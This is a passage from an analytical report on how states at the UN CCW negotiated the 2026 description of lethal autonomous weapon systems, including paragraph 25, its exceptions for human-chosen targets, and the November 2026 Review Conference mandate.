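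Experience with existing weapons also matters for new rules. Bode and colleagues argue that the use of air defence systems has already changed what armed forces regard as an appropriate degree of human control. Operators have less to do, but their remaining tasks are more complex. To exercise meaningful control, they would need to understand how the system reaches its results, know enough about the situation and be able to question the output. The researchers conclude that operators do not meet these conditions. The United States, by contrast, describes decades of use "without controversy", which shows that governments have accepted the practice but not that operators could have caught a mistake.

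Including a weapon in the characterization need not lead to a ban on it, because the two-tier approach would restrict some of the weapons in scope without banning them. Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked states that September to keep the characterization broad and use it as the scope for their work. The United States, which opposes a ban, has itself proposed rules in two tiers. Under the draft articles it submitted with six allies, the lawfulness of relying on an autonomous function may depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and "the urgency of the situation". A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would have a good case under such a rule, but a crew sending a Harpy to search for hours would need grounds other than urgency.

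American policy already exempts some weapons from a particular duty without changing the definition. Under the 2023 directive, some operator-supervised weapons that defend against objects do not need senior review, Breaking Defense reports, although they still count as autonomous.

States that own these weapons still have reason to be cautious. The Chair's summary of the first 2025 session, quoted by Sari, records that some delegations wanted a narrower text so as not to prohibit or regulate weapons that states already use lawfully. Some restrictions under discussion would also suit certain weapons badly. For example, a limit on the number of attacks makes sense for a munition searching for targets over land but could be dangerous for a gun defending against a salvo of missiles. This is a reason to write such limits carefully, with exceptions where necessary, but states can still acknowledge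 that the gun selects targets.

### Whether the talks exclude existing weapons

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, treats the question as settled. A note in its February 2025 briefing says that CCW discussions "exclude existing weapons systems" and that states therefore regard any ban as pre-emptive. The service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) contains the same note.

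The record does not support such a general statement. France, Italy and Russia wanted to confine the talks to future weapons, but Egypt's objection in 2017 shows that this position was disputed and was not a rule. The November 2024 characterization, which the briefing quotes, has no cut-off date. The briefing calls it similar to the American definition, which was meant to describe Aegis and Phalanx, and also mentions analysts who think the Harpy qualifies.

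Later exchanges also suggest that the talks did not exclude weapons simply because they already existed. In March 2026, some delegations warned that the draft could extend to existing weapons such as fire-and-forget and homing missiles. In August, Czechia made a request about air defences already in service. Participants widely regard mines and missiles fired at a preselected target as outside the category, not because of their age but because of how they work or because other rules cover them.

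Part of the confusion may come from the service's own terminology. Its 2026 primer contrasts LAWS with human-supervised weapons, although the Pentagon's definition covers both. Excluding supervised weapons can make LAWS look like a technology of the future, because it removes from the category weapons that navies have used for more than forty years.

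## From the 2023 report to the wording adopted in 2026

The report the GGE adopted in May 2023 did little to settle which weapons were under discussion. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, its only conclusion on characterization was that states had to consider how the technologies might develop. The report's main conclusion was that weapons based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS "must not be used if ..." with IHL. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, quotes this passage and calls the report disappointing.

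The group could agree on that rule without a definition because IHL already forbids using any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with it. The report left open which steps of an attack a machine must perform to qualify as a LAWS, whether it must be lethal, and whether setting target parameters counts as human intervention. States' competing answers are in a separate compilation, linked from UNODA's *What are LAWS?*

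The rolling text replaced that compilation with a single description, which the Chair revised repeatedly. The table compares the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 with paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report. Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph's opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

| Element | December 2025 draft | Paragraph 25, September 2026 |
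|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethal effect | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
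| Human role | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Sub-paragraph A | A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters | The same, but with an exception where people determine the specific target or group of targets |
| Sub-paragraph B | A system still counts if a particular use kills nobody | The same in substance |
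| Sub-paragraph C | States may change the description later | The same in substance |

Most of these changes date from the summer of 2026, and the group settled the most disputed ones in its final week. UNODA lists a new rolling text for 5 June, a draft report for 7 July and separate suggestions on paragraph 25 for 31 August. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair presented a revised report on 3 September and asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was still working on it.

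### Components "operating together"

The parts of an autonomous weapon can be in different places. A missile defence battery, for example, has a separate radar, control station and launchers. Russia wanted the description to cover systems whose sensors, command posts and weapons are separate units. Mexico supported "functionally integrated" because it showed that the parts did not have to be physically joined.

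The United States and Israel objected to the phrase. Israel argued that weapons rely on a great deal of outside information, and that under this wording the sources of that information could count as parts of the weapon. It proposed "their integral technological components" instead. The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, identifies and selects targets, according to a United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 31 August.

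That afternoon the Chair replaced the phrase with "that operate together", which he said had the same meaning but left less room for different interpretations. Several delegations accepted it at once. The United Arab Emirates found the old wording more precise and thought the new wording might be broader.

Sari agrees that the meaning may have changed. In his reading, functional integration limited the system to components that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was therefore not part of the system, because the battery can fire without that data. "Operating together" contains no such test. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the description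 further, since a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack.

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, and Sari suggests that under this wording they might also have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether states intended it. A state that wants a narrower reading can cite the Chair's assurance that the meaning is unchanged. It would be better to say in a future instrument that a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to find or attack targets. That would also help with India's concern that rules on weapons should not hamper the civilian uses that many of these components have.

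### Capability and design

The December draft covered systems that "can" carry out the three steps. India and Israel preferred "designed to". Israel argued that a weapon's design shows its intended use, and that earlier CCW protocols define weapons in this way. India said the change was not a red line. China wanted to limit the description further, to systems designed primarily to kill people. Its example was a device that lights up or marks battlefield targets, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances but is not the kind of weapon the group was worried about.

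The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be highly effective against tanks. Norway added that it is hard to prove what designers intended, and that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. Under China's wording, a munition built to destroy radars would fall outside the description even if it always killed the radar's crew.

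The Chair's redraft on 31 August briefly weakened the capability test by dropping the word "can". It described components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target, and Ireland objected that this could refer to a system's purpose rather than what it can do. The United Kingdom, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also wanted "can" restored, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. The final text uses "is capable of". Before adoption, the Chair stated for the record that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them.

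### The return of "identify"

The word "identify" returned to the list as a separate requirement, so a weapon must now be able to identify, select and engage a target to meet the definition. Norway called this a big concession because it had accepted identification only as an alternative to selection. It agreed to the longer list because sub-paragraph A made clear that a weapon still meets the definition when a person has set its target parameters.

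The extra requirement matters most for crude weapons such as pressure mines. They fit the ICRC's definition but probably not paragraph 25, because a mine that reacts to weight does not identify a vehicle in any ordinary sense.

South Africa proposed raising the threshold further by requiring that a system can "positively" identify its target. It wanted more certainty before an attack and clearer accountability afterwards. Norway sympathized with the aim but pointed out that the change would have the opposite effect, since a weapon too unreliable to identify anything positively would fall outside the description. Reliability is a sensible condition for using a weapon, but it does not belong in the description of the weapons the rules cover.

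### Loss of life

The word "lethal" is in the group's mandate, but the December draft did not require a weapon to be able to kill. Russia argued that the draft went beyond the mandate because it would also cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure, and proposed adding "causing death to a person". The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", and South Korea suggested either phrase.

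Panama objected that IHL does not define lethal force and that it protects civilians from injury as well as death. It asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would now fall outside the text. Mexico feared that a reference to lethality would exclude a whole range of weapons. Norway argued that nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until after it had fired. Brazil suggested "physical force" as a compromise, and Switzerland suggested just "force", which the United States was open to.

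South Korea replied that the opening sentence and sub-paragraph B did not conflict if the first described what a weapon could do and the second what happened in a particular attack. The Chair agreed and included "with lethal force" in his redraft of 31 August. The final text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which reads even more like a requirement that somebody die. To prevent that reading, the Chair recorded on 4 September that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, according to a United Nations transcript. A Harpy that destroys an unoccupied radar is therefore still covered, because it could have killed the operators.

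This answers Norway's objection and most of Panama's, since a weapon that can take off a limb can usually kill. It does not fully answer Senegal, which asked why an autonomous system that causes other harm should be excluded because it lacks lethal force. The Chair told Senegal that sub-paragraph B covered such systems. But in the December draft that provision concerned "a LAWS" used without loss of life, so it applied only to weapons that already met the description. His statement on 4 September likewise referred to systems with the capability described in the opening sentence. A machine that can disable vehicles or injure people but cannot kill them therefore appears to be outside paragraph 25. Few weapons are limited in this way, so those who wanted the reference to lethality gained less than the length of the dispute suggests.

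### The exception for a specific target or group of targets

The June 2026 draft added an exception to sub-paragraph A for systems used in attacks where the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood this as a way to exclude fire-and-forget missiles. Türkiye insisted on keeping the exception in full. Norway regarded the new draft as a marked step back because even a weapon with a preselected target can raise concerns if it operates for a long time or over a wide area.

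#### What counts as a group

Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, the exception would cancel the first sentence of sub-paragraph A, under which a weapon still meets the definition when people set only the characteristics of its targets. The ICRC wanted to prevent this by changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each object in the group. Brazil, Switzerland, Austria and others supported the change.

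The Chair kept his wording. He argued that every member of a "group of specific targets" would be an individual target, which would make the word "group" superfluous. Pakistan and Mexico were willing to drop the word and refer only to a "specific target or targets". This would have been the clearest wording, but it could have required a commander to pick out every vehicle in a column before the exception applied.

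On 4 September the Chair read out an understanding that addressed the concern. Under it, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if they give the system a category or class and the system selects which objects within it to attack. The US directive makes much the same distinction.

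The ICRC and Pakistan got much of what they wanted, but in a spoken understanding rather than in the paragraph. A government that later prefers a looser reading could argue that it agreed only to the text. The understanding should still carry weight, because the Chair read it out in a formal meeting before adoption and invited comments. Only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute his explanation of the phrase.

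#### What happens as time passes

Brazil identified a second weakness in the exception. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at a particular truck and the munition searches for hours or days. The crew has chosen the target, but the truck may be parked outside a school by the time the munition finds it. A conventional fire-and-forget missile arrives soon after launch, when the crew still has a fair idea of what is around the target. Ireland called the exception a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels.

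Brazil proposed that the exception should apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The Chair shortened this to "the moment of engagement", which satisfied Pakistan, but Singapore and India objected that crews cannot know exactly when a missile will hit a moving target. Türkiye warned that loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles with human-chosen targets would now fall within the description. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack", but India doubted that anyone could say what determining the circumstances meant.

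India and Singapore argued that limits on time and area belonged among the measures later in the report, where the December draft had them. But those measures apply only to LAWS, so if the exception removes Brazil's munition from the category, the limits designed for long searches do not apply to it. In the understanding of 4 September, the Chair explained who must determine the targets but did not mention how long the choice stays valid. A fixed limit on the time between the crew's last check and the strike would have been easier to apply than a reference to circumstances, although states would have found it hard to agree on a number.

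### Three weapons under paragraph 25

Paragraph 25, read with the Chair's understanding, gives fairly clear results for a fire-and-forget missile, a Harpy and a missile defence battery, though the results depend partly on how armed forces use these weapons.

The description does not cover a fire-and-forget missile launched at a particular tank, because the crew has determined the specific target. The exception settles this case, which the December draft had left unclear. The same missile is covered if the crew sends it to attack any tank in a valley.

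The definition covers the Harpy in its normal role because "hostile radars in this area" describes a class of targets, so the exception does not apply. If a crew had located one radar and sent the Harpy to destroy only that one, the exception would apply, even if the Harpy spent two hours searching for it.

A *missile defence battery* in automatic mode is also covered, even though its purpose is defensive, because it chooses among incoming missiles that nobody has individually determined. If the crew must approve every launch, they arguably determine each target and the exception applies, although this again depends on whether quickly approving the computer's proposal counts as determining the target.

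Norway thought some delegations wanted the paragraph to leave out uncontroversial weapons such as close-in defence guns and certain fire-and-forget munitions. The exception excludes the missiles but not a gun like the Phalanx in automatic mode, so it largely fails to meet Czechia's request for care with air defences. States that want an exemption will have to seek one under sub-paragraph C, which leaves the description open to change.

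Pakistan valued sub-paragraph C because it let the group adopt a working description and improve it later in negotiations. Norway was more cautious and expected states to find it easier to narrow a broad description later than to broaden a narrow one. Under a consensus rule, that is a good reason to start broad.

### Türkiye's reservation

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings. It also declared that the elements as a whole create no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

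On paragraph 25, this adds little to sub-paragraph C. The objection to a treaty matters more, because it allows Türkiye to accept the wording in September and later oppose using it as a treaty definition.

In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the inclusion of a characterization but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which was a majority of the parties, but moving to negotiations required consensus.

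### The Review Conference of November 2026

The draft report of 3 September recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

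Thöni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate". The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most states wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that it set no clear path to a treaty.

Thöni expected the new process to establish which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate. The agreed description gives states a starting point for that work, but they have more reason to contest its wording if the instrument will be binding.
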